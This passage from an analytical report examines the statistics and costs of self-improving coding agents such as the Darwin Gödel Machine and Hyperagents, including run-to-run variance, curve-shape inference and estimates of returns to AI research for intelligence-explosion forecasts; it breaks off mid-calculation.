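Each version of the Darwin Gödel Machine had only one SWE-bench run. Rong He's simulation gives a rough guide to how much runs might differ. Nine in ten simulated runs had a highest score between 37% and 65%. The frozen-modifier version scored 39.0%, which is inside that range. Its 11-point deficit is more than two standard errors if only the choice of tasks varies, but it may be unremarkable once variation between runs is included. The version without an archive scored 23.0%, far below the range, so the case for the archive is stronger than the case for the evolving modifier.

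Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and conclude that the results are consistent and reproducible. The final scores averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Scores of 38%, 42% and 42% on a 50-task test would give these figures. If those were the scores, the published run, at 38.0%, was the lowest of the three and was not chosen for scoring well.

Three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely, however. Assuming a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 2.3 points is compatible with a true value between about 1 and 14. The final score is also the maximum of many noisy scores, and maxima vary less than individual scores. With 41 equally good agents per run, the best score on 50 tasks would vary by only about 3 points from run to run. Similar final scores therefore don't show that the runs found equally good agents.

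The number of runs often matters more than the number of tasks when estimating a method's average result. Suppose the final agent's true success rate is near 50% and has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. One run tested on 600 tasks would estimate the method's average with a standard error of 5.4 points. Ten runs, each tested on a different set of 60 tasks, would reduce the standard error to 2.6 points with the same number of final test attempts, but would require paying for ten times as many runs.

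### What five runs can show

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported the median with a 95% bootstrap interval. To calculate the interval, they drew five results at random from those five, with repeats allowed, took the median, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median of each draw is always one of the five original results. The worst and best results are each the median in nearly 6% of draws, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the worst run to the best. In mathematics grading, for example, the five gains with transferred hyperagents ranged from 54 to 63 points, which is also the published interval. The range of five runs contains the true median about 94% of the time, so the interval is a fair guide to the median, but not to how bad an unlucky sixth run might be.

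The paper compares methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and reports several results as p < 0.05. The test pairs the runs of two methods, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones favor one method. If the methods are equally good, each of the five differences is equally likely to be positive or negative, which makes 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. The probability that all five favor one particular method is 1/32, or 0.031. A two-sided test also counts the case where all five favor the other method, so its exact p-value cannot be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625.

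The published values must therefore come from a one-sided test or an approximation. Mintlify's documentation of the released code describes one-sided comparisons, which would explain the values but doesn't establish which option produced them. A one-sided test is defensible if the researchers predicted the direction in advance. If they tested each comparison in both directions, the chance of a false alarm per comparison is 6%, because all five pairs could favor either side. In either case, p < 0.05 here means only that all five pairs differed in the same direction.

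The main finding doesn't depend on this choice, because every run with a transferred hyperagent gained more than every run with the initial agent. These runs have no natural pairing, so a test that compares the two groups as a whole is more suitable. Ten results can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only two of those put the five largest gains in one group, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.008. Chance is a poor explanation of this gap, whatever share of it came from fixing the answer format.

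Five runs per group are far too few to show whether gains carry over from one run to the next, which is the most important question for compounding. In mathematics grading, the runs that started with transferred hyperagents had a median final score 3 points higher, which is not a significant difference. The runs in each group spanned 17 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 7. With that much variation, five runs per group would reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, and detecting a true difference of 3 points would take more than 90 runs per group. The result is therefore compatible with either no accumulation or a substantial amount of it.

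### A study with ten runs per condition

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, used a more careful design to test whether a short statement of values in an agent's instructions changes what it builds. One statement, openness, favors bold changes, and another, conservation, favors small, well-tested ones. They also tested two other value statements and two controls: a sentence telling the agent that it has no values, and a placebo text of similar length about things like birdsong and evening light. Each of the six conditions had ten runs on each of six programming tasks, or 360 runs in all.

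The agent improves a separate program, not its own scaffold, and each of the 15 iterations continues from the last, without a branching archive. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about recursive self-improvement, but its methods would suit research on it. After the run, a scorer outside the agent's workspace tests every version on held-out data. The main result is the score at the final iteration rather than the highest score in the run, which avoids selecting a version that scored well by luck. The p-values come from two-sided permutation tests, which shuffle the condition labels 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one.

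Some effects are clear with ten runs. On a contest problem about drawing a polygon around one kind of fish while avoiding another, every openness run beat every conservation run. Other effects remain uncertain, such as the difference in matching product records, where openness averaged 66.7 on a 100-point scale and the agent without values averaged 63.7 (p = 0.36). Many of the gaps between self-improving agents are about this size and were measured with only one run of each system.

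The study also shows that a single good run can mislead. On product matching, the best openness run scored 76.0, above the 70.1 of the strongest published neural network in the comparison, but the average openness run scored below that network. In a task on finding formulas that fit data, the median error was over 100 times as large without values as with openness. But the best run was one without values, so comparing only the best runs would have reversed the result.

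Even this design produces doubtful findings. In the number game 2048, agents with the placebo text scored 18% lower than agents without values (p = 0.037). The irrelevant text may have distracted them, but the difference could also be due to chance. Liang and colleagues made this comparison on six tasks without adjusting the p-values for the number of tests. If the placebo had no effect on any task, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The difference is also much less clear when the score is averaged over all 15 iterations (p = 0.23), and it disappears when the six tasks are pooled.

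### How one large jump can determine the shape

In a plot of the running best over 80 iterations, most points only repeat the previous value, so the plot's information lies in the size and timing of a few jumps.

On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 20.5 points to reach an agent that scored 40.5%, then another 9.5 points after it. The next table holds both gains fixed and varies only the iteration at which the 40.5% agent appears.

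| Iteration of the 40.5% agent | Points per iteration before | Points per iteration after | Apparent shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (actual) | 0.85 | 0.17 | Slowing sharply |
| 48 (invented) | 0.43 | 0.30 | Nearly straight |
| 60 (invented) | 0.34 | 0.48 | Speeding up |

A forecaster could see any of the three shapes in such a run, depending on when one useful edit happened to appear. Dividing the curve right after a large jump also makes the slowdown look bigger than it would if the dividing point had been chosen in advance. The slowdown in this run is larger than noise in the scores can explain, but another run might not slow down at the same point.

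Random timing often makes a run appear to slow down or speed up. Suppose a run has five equal jumps, each equally likely to fall in the first or second half, so there is no underlying trend. In 12 of the 32 possible arrangements, at least four of the jumps fall in the same half, so more than a third of such runs would appear to slow down or speed up markedly.

The running best also tends to flatten on its own. In the example with equally good agents at 40%, its expected value is about 50% after ten agents, 52% after 20 and 54% after 41. This looks like diminishing returns, although the agents never improve. More runs don't remove the effect, because the median of several running bests flattens too. To learn the shape of the actual improvement curve, researchers have to retest the leading agent on fresh tasks at fixed intervals.

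### A likelihood comparison on invented data

Suppose they do this every 20 iterations, with 60 fresh tasks each time. The results in the next table are invented. Three curves, with t as the number of iterations, all start at 20% and reach 50% at iteration 80:

- straight: 20 + 0.375 × t
- shrinking gains: 70 − 50 × 0.4^(t/80)
- accelerating: 20 × 2.5^(t/80)

| Iteration | Tasks solved (invented) | Straight | Shrinking gains | Accelerating |
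|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 20 | 18 of 60 (30.0%) | 27.5% | 30.2% | 25.1% |
| 40 | 20 of 60 (33.3%) | 35.0% | 38.4% | 31.6% |
| 60 | 27 of 60 (45.0%) | 42.5% | 44.9% | 39.8% |
| 80 | 30 of 60 (50.0%) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Log-likelihood | | −116.34 | −116.46 | −116.87 |

The likelihood of a curve is the probability of the observed results if that curve is true. Its logarithm is a sum over the checkpoints, where s is the number of tasks solved and p the success rate that the curve predicts:

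log-likelihood = sum of [s × ln(p) + (60 − s) × ln(1 − p)]

At iteration 20, for instance, the straight line contributes 18 × ln(0.275) + 42 × ln(0.725) = −36.74, and the accelerating curve contributes −37.01. The table leaves out the first and last checkpoints and a constant term, all of which add the same amount to every curve.

The best and worst totals differ by 0.53, so the data are e^0.53 ≈ 1.7 times as probable under the straight line as under acceleration. Someone who began with equal confidence in the three curves would end with 40% for the straight line, 36% for shrinking gains and 24% for acceleration. The rise from 20% to 50% is clear after 300 task attempts, but a forecaster can learn almost nothing from them about its shape. Real fits are harder still, because each curve's parameters must be estimated from the data and the estimates can fit the noise.

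Larger tests would make it easier to tell which curve a run follows. Distinguishing shrinking gains from acceleration would take about 400 fresh tasks at each checkpoint. Distinguishing either from a straight line would take about 1,500, three times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. With that many tasks, the data would favor the true curve by at least 20 to 1 in nine cases out of ten, but this would establish the shape of only one run.

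### How many runs, and how long

A simple measure of shape makes it possible to estimate how many runs are needed. Let the bend be the gain in the first half of a run minus the gain in the second half:

bend = 2 × midpoint score − starting score − final score

It is positive for shrinking gains, zero for a straight line and negative for acceleration. Suppose that the midpoint and final scores each vary by 5 points from run to run, independently and including test error. This is an assumption between the 2.3 points in the Polyglot runs and the roughly 7 points in mathematics grading. The bend then has a standard deviation of 5 × √(2² + 1²) ≈ 11.2 points. For an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero at the usual 5% level, the number of runs is about

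runs = (2.8 × 11.2 / bend)² + 2

where the final 2 corrects for small samples.

| Length of each run | Bend, shrinking gains | Runs needed | Bend, acceleration | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 iterations | +6.8 points | 24 | −6.8 points | 24 |
| 120 iterations | +12.4 points | 9 | −19.5 points | 5 |

Extending the runs from 80 to 120 iterations reduces the number needed from 24 to nine or fewer, because the curves separate quickly after iteration 80. This cuts the total from 1,920 iterations to 1,080 or less, so a few long runs are better than many short ones for learning the curve's shape. The benchmark limits how long the runs can usefully be, since the accelerating curve would reach 100% at about iteration 140. Even before then, the shape depends on whether scores are plotted in percentage points or log-odds, so researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

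The next table shows how many runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two versions of a system, such as an evolving and a frozen modifier. It assumes that the true quality of the final agent varies by 5 points between runs and that scores are near 50%.

| True difference | 60 fresh tasks per run | 200 fresh tasks per run | 500 fresh tasks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
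| 10 points | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 points | 43 | 25 | 20 |
| 3 points | 118 | 67 | 54 |

About seven runs of each version would be enough to check a gap like the Darwin Gödel Machine's 11 points on SWE-bench, which is expensive but feasible. Checking the smaller gaps between competing systems would take dozens of runs and may not be worth the money.

### A sound replicated design

An experiment on compounding that avoids these problems could work as follows.

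1. *Write down the plan first.* It names the main measure, the scale, the length of the runs and the statistical test, including whether the test is one-sided.
2. *Match the conditions.* All versions begin with the same agent and base model and have the same budget in money or computing, not just the same number of iterations.
3. *Keep three sets of tasks.* Agents learn from the first, the system chooses parents and final agents by the second, and the third is only for reporting. Zhang and colleagues did this for paper decisions and mathematics grading in *Hyperagents*, but not for coding, where the feedback tasks also determined the choice of parents.
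4. *Retest at fixed intervals.* The agent that currently leads on the second set attempts tasks from the third, and its score may fall. No result from these tests goes back into the run.
5. *Report every run.* The number of independent runs is the sample size, however many tasks each agent attempted. Failed runs count, because leaving them out is another way of selecting the best.

This would give a trustworthy improvement curve. To test for compounding as well, researchers would freeze the improver at several stages of each run, such as iterations 0, 40, 80 and 120, and compare how much each version improves the same starting agent, which should already answer in the right format.

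The mathematics grading results suggest that testing for acceleration is feasible. When only the meta agent came from an earlier run, the five gains had a standard deviation of 4.5 points. With similar variation, 14 independent runs per stage would be enough to detect a 5-point difference between two stages. Acceleration requires these differences to grow from stage to stage, and detecting that growth would take more runs. With three equally spaced stages measured in separate runs, the change from one difference to the next has a standard deviation of 4.5 × √(1² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 11 points, so detecting a 5-point increase would take about 40 runs per stage.

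## What each gain costs in money and computing

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks. The frozen-modifier version and the version without an archive cost about $10,000 each. At those prices, seven runs each of the full system and the frozen-modifier version, enough to check the 11-point gap between them, would cost about $224,000.

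If self-improvement compounds, the agent gets better at improving itself, so each gain should take less money or computing than the one before. But in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, the cost of a gain rose.

### The price of a percentage point

The run gained 30 points for $22,000, or about $730 per point. This average combines cheap early points with expensive later ones, so it is a poor guide to what a longer run would achieve. Forecasting that requires the marginal cost, which is the cost of the next point.

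Zhang and colleagues report only a total cost, so the table gives two estimates of the marginal cost. One assumes that every iteration cost the same, and the other assumes that iterations after agent 24 each cost 50% more than the earlier ones.

| | First 24 iterations | Next 56 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 20.5 | 9.5 |
| Cost, equal iterations | $6,600 | $15,400 |
| Cost per point, equal iterations | $320 | $1,620 |
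| Cost, later iterations 50% dearer | $4,900 | $17,100 |
| Cost per point, later iterations 50% dearer | $240 | $1,800 |

The cost of a point rose fivefold under the first assumption and more than sevenfold under the second. The second is probably more accurate, because strong agents take longer tests and tend to cost more to run. The time per point also rose, from about 5 hours early in the run to 25 hours later, based on an average of 4.2 hours per iteration. These figures come from one run, and dividing it right after a large jump exaggerates the difference between the early and late periods.

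Zhang and colleagues point out that companies pay teams of experts to build the leading coding agents, so an automated run may be cheaper than the human labor. They may be right, although the agent from this run solved two fewer tasks than OpenHands, which is open source. Even if a run costs less than engineers do, it doesn't follow that each further gain will get cheaper over time.

### Where the money goes

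According to Zhang and colleagues, testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, or $5.83 per task. We can estimate most of the total cost from this figure and the number of working child agents.

| Item | Tasks attempted | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the first agent | 60 | $350 |
| Screening 80 children | 80 × 10 | $4,670 |
| Further tests of 41 working children | 41 × 50 | $11,960 |
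| Everything else | | $5,020 |
| Total | | $22,000 |

The last item covers the 140-task tests of the strongest agents, at about $820 each, o1's diagnoses, and the writing of 80 modifications. Even if no agent had taken the larger test, testing would account for 77% of the bill. If five agents took it, the share would be 96%, leaving about $12 for each modification and its diagnosis. The estimate may overstate the cost of testing broken children, which can fail quickly. Even if screening them cost nothing, the first two rounds of testing would make up two thirds of the bill.

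Testing whether an edit helps therefore costs much more than writing it, so a run with more working children costs more. The full system produced about 41 working children at roughly $540 each, while the two cheaper versions each produced about 26 at roughly $385 each. The full run cost 2.2 times as much because it had 1.6 times as many working children and spent 1.4 times as much on each.

Testing is cheaper on Polyglot with o3-mini solving the tasks. A 60-task test costs about $5, so testing 80 child agents would cost at most $400. Claude still writes the modifications, and that could well cost more than the testing.

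In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues measure computing use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. They estimate that a run of 100 iterations on judging papers and designing robot rewards uses 33 million tokens for self-modification and 50.6 million for testing, so testing accounts for 61% of the total. Grading 100 mathematics solutions takes 0.11 million tokens, compared with 0.5 million for judging 100 papers, so testing would account for only about a quarter of the tokens in a run on mathematics grading alone. These counts exclude the computing needed to train the simulated robots.

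Testing can account for most of the cost even when it uses no language model. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes SATLUTION, which uses coding agents to improve SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true. Testing the solvers took about 90,000 CPU-hours (a CPU-hour is one processor core running for an hour), worth an estimated $9,000 to $13,500. The agents' tokens cost $1,938, less than a fifth of the combined total.

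### One full run or two cheaper ones

One full Darwin Gödel Machine run costs $2,000 more than two runs with the frozen modifier, but the published comparison uses one run of each.

If every iteration cost the same, the full system was the cheaper way to reach about 40%. It gained its first 20.5 points for $6,600, while the frozen modifier gained 19 points for $10,000. This advantage depends largely on when agent 24 happened to appear. Over the whole run, the frozen modifier cost less per point, about $530 compared with $730 for the full system, but its run ended before the stage where further gains became more expensive.

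There are two simple ways to match the budgets:

- *Stop the full run at $10,000.* With equal spending per iteration, that is after iteration 36. The best score was then at least 40.5%, still ahead of the frozen modifier's 39.0%.
- *Give the frozen modifier a second run and keep the better result.* If final scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the better of two runs is on average 2.8 points above the mean. With a standard deviation of 8.5 points, roughly the spread in Rong He's simulation, it is 4.8 points above. If 39.0% was a typical result, two runs would reach about 42% to 44%.

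The full system keeps a lead in both cases, but probably a smaller one than 11 points.

The $22,000 spent on the evolution run could also pay for more attempts with the first agent. At $5.83 each, it would buy about 3,800 attempts, or 19 at each of the 200 tasks. The number of tasks solved would depend on how often the agent can recognize a correct patch. For a few hundred tasks, repeated attempts could be the better purchase. But because the evolution run is paid for only once, its cost per task falls as the number of tasks grows. Over 20,000 tasks, it would be about $1.10 per task, much less than one extra attempt at each.

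### Comparisons with equal budgets

A fair test would give every version the same amount of money for diagnoses, edits and tests, and run each until the money runs out. The versions would include an evolving improver, a frozen one, a plain search that edits only the first agent, and repeated attempts with the first agent unchanged. Each would need several runs and a final test on fresh tasks.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* meets several of these conditions. It compares ways of searching for scaffold edits, with 12 runs per method and a final score on tasks that the search did not use. Every complete search used 9,280 task evaluations per run on Polyglot and 8,496 on HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises.

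One search chose parents by the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method and tested every child. Another, the edit-scoring method, tried to predict an edit's value before testing it. It first tested 96 edits and fitted a simple formula to the results, using the parent's score and eight numbers that summarize the edit. At each later step, it generated eight edits and tested only the one with the highest predicted score. The best of the first 96 edits also serves as the result of a plain search, because each modified either the starting scaffold or one of its direct children.

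| Base model and benchmark | Starting scaffold | Best of 96 edits | Huxley method | Edit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.6% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 82.8% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 24.2% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

The plain search achieved 41% to 67% of the Huxley method's gain. It used only about two thirds to three quarters of the budget to test its edits, so it might have done somewhat better with the rest. Building on earlier edits for many generations still seems to have been worth the money, but a large part of the gain was available within two generations.

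Edit scoring had the highest average in all four settings, but its lead over the Huxley method is uncertain. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the lead was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7. Both methods had the same budget of evaluations, but edit scoring wrote 288 edits per run while the Huxley method wrote 144 or 176, so they wouldn't have cost exactly the same. Writing more edits is sensible when edits cost much less than tests.

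The study doesn't compare an evolving improver with a frozen one, so it can't show whether self-modification made later edits cheaper. The closest comparison with repeated attempts is the experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues on command-line tasks, in which five attempts with the original scaffold beat five rounds of evolution. The budgets are similar because the number of rounds equals the number of attempts, though evolution has the added expense of making the edits.

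### Savings from better search methods

The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored higher than its predecessors on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and Wang and colleagues report that it used 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours. That figure is presumably a comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine, since SICA broke down partway through its budget.

Part of the saving in CPU-hours may come from scheduling, because the Huxley-Gödel Machine can create and test agents at the same time, which keeps the allocated processors busy. The saving did not come from attempting fewer tasks, since both systems had 800 evaluations. CPU-hours don't include the price of the language model, so the saving in dollars could be much smaller.

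Liu and colleagues ran the Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines on a server with eight Nvidia H100s, processors designed for AI. A GPU-hour is one of these processors running for an hour. All the runs had the same number of evaluations and modifications.

| Base model and benchmark | System | Hours | Gain (points) | GPU-hours per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | Huxley | 93 | 5.0 | 149 |
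| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | Mendel | 96 | 10.0 | 77 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, SWE-bench Verified | Huxley | 150 | 6.7 | 179 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, SWE-bench Verified | Mendel | 148 | 8.4 | 141 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Polyglot | Huxley | 44 | 27.1 | 13 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Polyglot | Mendel | 40 | 42.4 | 8 |

The Mendel Gödel Machine cost less per point in all three pairs. The evidence from SWE-bench is weak, because the machine's lead there was three tasks with one model and one task with the other. The choice of base model made a difference of similar size. Qwen3-Coder-Next is larger and specialized for coding, but its runs took about 50% longer, and the Mendel run with it gained less.

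Assuming an H100 rents for $2 to $3 per hour, the 96-hour run cost about $1,500 to $2,300, or $150 to $230 per point, compared with $730 per point for the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the later run used a different model, a stronger starting agent and a smaller budget, so the difference in price doesn't measure progress in self-improvement. Any saving that came from the search method is due to the people who designed it.

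### Better agents can cost more to run

Zhang and colleagues report that the Darwin Gödel Machine's higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the first agent, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. The higher cost may come from steps like the retries and extra candidate patches that the best agent added to its workflow.

For someone who uses the agent, the relevant figure is

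cost per solved task = cost per attempted task / success rate

The success rate rose from 20% to 50%, so the evolved agent costs less per solved task only if it costs less than 2.5 times as much per attempt. For example, if the first agent costs $5.83 per attempt, each solved task costs about $29. An evolved agent with the same cost per attempt would lower that to about $12, but one that cost three times as much per attempt would raise it to about $35.

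Higher running costs also make the search more expensive, because every child has to attempt the benchmark. If an agent costs three times as much per task, testing it on 60 tasks costs $1,050 instead of $350. The edits would then have to produce almost three times the gain to keep the cost per point from rising.

SICA's utility formula gives a saving of $1 per task the same weight as five percentage points of score, so a cheaper agent can rank above a higher-scoring one. Most other archive-based systems select by score alone, which does not directly favor cheaper agents.

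The improver can become more expensive as it runs. *Gödel Agent* (2024) reports that 30 rounds of self-improvement across four sets of reasoning and knowledge tasks cost about $15, compared with $300 for an earlier method, Meta Agent Search. Most of the $15 comes from the agent's growing record of its own history. If each round adds one page and the agent rereads every page each time, it reads 30 pages in the 30th round and 465 over the whole run. A better way of discarding old material would lower this cost, and an agent could in principle discover one itself.

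### Separating the loop from other sources of savings

For each iteration, the cost of a gain depends on three quantities:

cost per point = (cost of writing an edit + cost of testing it) / average gain per edit

An improver can lower this cost by writing edits that help more often, spending less to write each one, or needing fewer tests to recognize a good one. Growth compounds only if these savings come from the agent's own earlier improvements and outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further gains.

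Costs can also fall for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues expect methods like theirs to become more affordable as models improve and computing gets cheaper. That would allow more and longer runs even if every improver stayed the same. Better search methods also lower costs, and people have designed nearly all of them so far.

The cost of a gain could fall steeply with very little compounding. In an invented example, a gain costs $20,000 in one year and $2,000 in a later year, a tenfold drop. If model prices fell by a factor of four and a new search method halved the number of tests, those two changes would explain a factor of eight. Only the remaining factor of 1.25 could come from self-improvement.

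Researchers could isolate the loop's contribution by comparing an early and a later improver from the same starting point, as in the test for compounding, and recording how many tokens and CPU-hours each uses to reach the same score. These units are better than dollars here because they don't change when a supplier lowers its prices.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that 50 iterations of the mathematics grading experiments in *Hyperagents* use about 22 million tokens. Frozen meta agents from earlier runs reached a median score of 63.0% with that budget. Runs that began with the initial agent and could improve their meta agents reached 61.0% after 200 iterations, or about 88 million tokens. Reusing an evolved meta agent therefore saved up to about 66 million tokens.

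The earlier run that produced the meta agent had used about 84 million tokens. If new fields brought similar savings, the savings would make up for this in the second field, or sooner if the agents that the earlier run produced for papers and robots are useful themselves. The saving may be smaller in practice, because the runs from the initial agent could have come close to 61.0% well before their last iteration, and evolved meta agents may use more tokens per modification. Much of the saving could also come from fixing the answer format sooner.

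## Estimating returns to research effort from self-improvement runs

Capability growth speeds up only if improvers get better faster than further gains get harder to find. Forecasters express this balance with an equation from the economics of innovation and a number, r, which they estimate from the history of AI research. Most of those estimates leave out better scaffolds, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* A single archive-based run is compatible with almost any value of r, even though it isolates scaffold improvements and its logs record every test and score.

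### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, for example the hours of research that AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips. Let R be the research input, such as the number of researchers. The equation is

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly further gains get harder. If β is 1, the growth rate from the same research effort halves each time A doubles. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β.

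If AI systems do all the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. R then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time when r is above 1 and falls when r is below 1. The table shows how many months each doubling of A takes if the first takes 12 months and λ is 1.

| Doubling | r = 2 (β = 0.5) | r = 1 (β = 1) | r = 0.67 (β = 1.5) |
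|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| Third | 6.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 12.0 | 48.0 |
| Total | 33.7 | 60.0 | 134.9 |

r determines only whether growth speeds up, and the rate of speedup depends on λ − β. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is also 2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, compared with 71% in the table.

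In the r = 2 column, all the later doublings together would take less than eight more months, so A would become infinite after 41 months, which is physically impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that such growth requires the generation time, the time for one cycle of the feedback loop, to shrink toward zero. With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but A never becomes infinite.

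The assumption that R rises in proportion to A is strong. If R instead rises by f percent when A rises by 1 percent, growth accelerates when f × r exceeds 1. A high r is therefore not enough for acceleration if better software contributes little to research.

### Published estimates of r

| Field | Central estimate | Uncertainty | Measure of research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | A replication found 0.25 | Research spending |
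| Stockfish chess program | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Computer vision, reinforcement learning, language models | 1.2 to 1.9 | 90% intervals from 0.4–2.7 to 1.1–3.2 | Published papers |
| Language models, company data | about 0.96 | Not reported | OpenAI's staff and computing |
| AI software as a whole | about 1 | Not reported | Staff and computing at leading companies |

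The figure for the US economy comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports the replication and the estimate for Stockfish. Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish because its developers measure the playing strength that each change adds. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have added the same strength. For four other kinds of software, its median estimates of r were above 1, but not significantly.

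The third and fourth rows come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill consider their data flawed because counting papers on language models misses ideas borrowed from other fields, and because they had only a multi-year average growth rate for the output. For the company figure, they divided the yearly growth in software efficiency (1.1 in natural logarithms) by a weighted average of the growth in computing (1.3) and staff (0.85), which gives 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96.

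Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which of these estimates is used. Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three AI fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. With the Stockfish value, progress would slow down.

Chan and colleagues also list reasons why r could be higher or lower than estimated. Computing grew quickly over the same years, so the estimates may be too high because they credit software with gains that came from hardware. Leaving out scaffolds and other improvements made after training biases the estimates downward. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that software efficiency, which it estimates doubles about every six months, probably grows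 faster than the research effort behind it. A later forecast by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), acknowledges that both papers draw heavily on a single 2024 study by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the estimates are less independent than they seem.

The last row comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They estimate that software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1 and the outcome depends on f. They calculate that growth would accelerate without extra people or chips if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, raised research effort by at least 15%. The actual figure is about 9%, even if one accepts the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's engineers reported. This puts f × r at roughly 0.6.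 Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising and don't rule out that it will soon pass 1.

### Whether scarce compute blocks the feedback

The equation includes only researchers' labor as an input, but AI research also needs computing power for experiments. If the number of AI researchers grows and the number of chips stays the same, the researchers may have to wait for results.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labor can replace compute. The table shows how much total research input grows when compute stays fixed and research labor increases 8-fold or 1,000-fold. The calculation sets compute's initial share of research spending at two thirds, close to Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI.

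| σ | Labor × 8 | Labor × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (labor replaces compute easily) | 2.7 | 174 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0 (labor cannot replace compute) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At σ = 1, the effective r is a third of the original, which would put all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. If σ is below 1, even unlimited labor can raise research input only to a fixed maximum. Growth could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

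Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought so much more of it that the estimate was 2.58. But the leading models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing, the estimate was −0.10, effectively zero. The two estimates imply opposite answers, although they rest on the same 27 yearly observations. Both also assume that research computing was always a third of training computing, which Whitfill and Wu consider an especially serious weakness in the second estimate.

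In reply to the bottleneck argument, Forethought says that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. However, better algorithms make training the leading models more efficient in the same proportion, so a company that uses the savings to train stronger models can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Forethought's reply therefore depends on whether AI researchers would get steadily better at predicting full-scale results from small experiments. A fixed ability to do so would raise the number of useful experiments only once.

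Two papers from September 2026 leave the dispute open. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed because researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, but the value of some methods may be visible only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 per year at the largest scale and only 1.5 at small scale, so part of past software progress may have depended on increases in computing power. They also offer a more optimistic reading, in which researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected computing power to grow.

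Archive-based agents have the same problem on a small scale. Writing edits corresponds to research labor and testing them to experiments, and testing made up at least two thirds of the Darwin Gödel Machine's estimated costs. The edit-scoring method in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* replaced some tests with labor by writing more edits than it tested. It finished only slightly ahead of the Huxley method, so doing so helped at most a little.

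### A calculation from the Darwin Gödel Machine's run

To estimate r from a run, we have to choose an input and an output. Suppose the input is total spending and the output is the odds of solving a SWE-bench task. Between agent 24 and the end of the run, total spending rose from about $6,600 to $22,000, which is 1.74 doublings. The odds rose from 0.68 to 1.0, or 0.55 doublings. If better agents added nothing to the research input,

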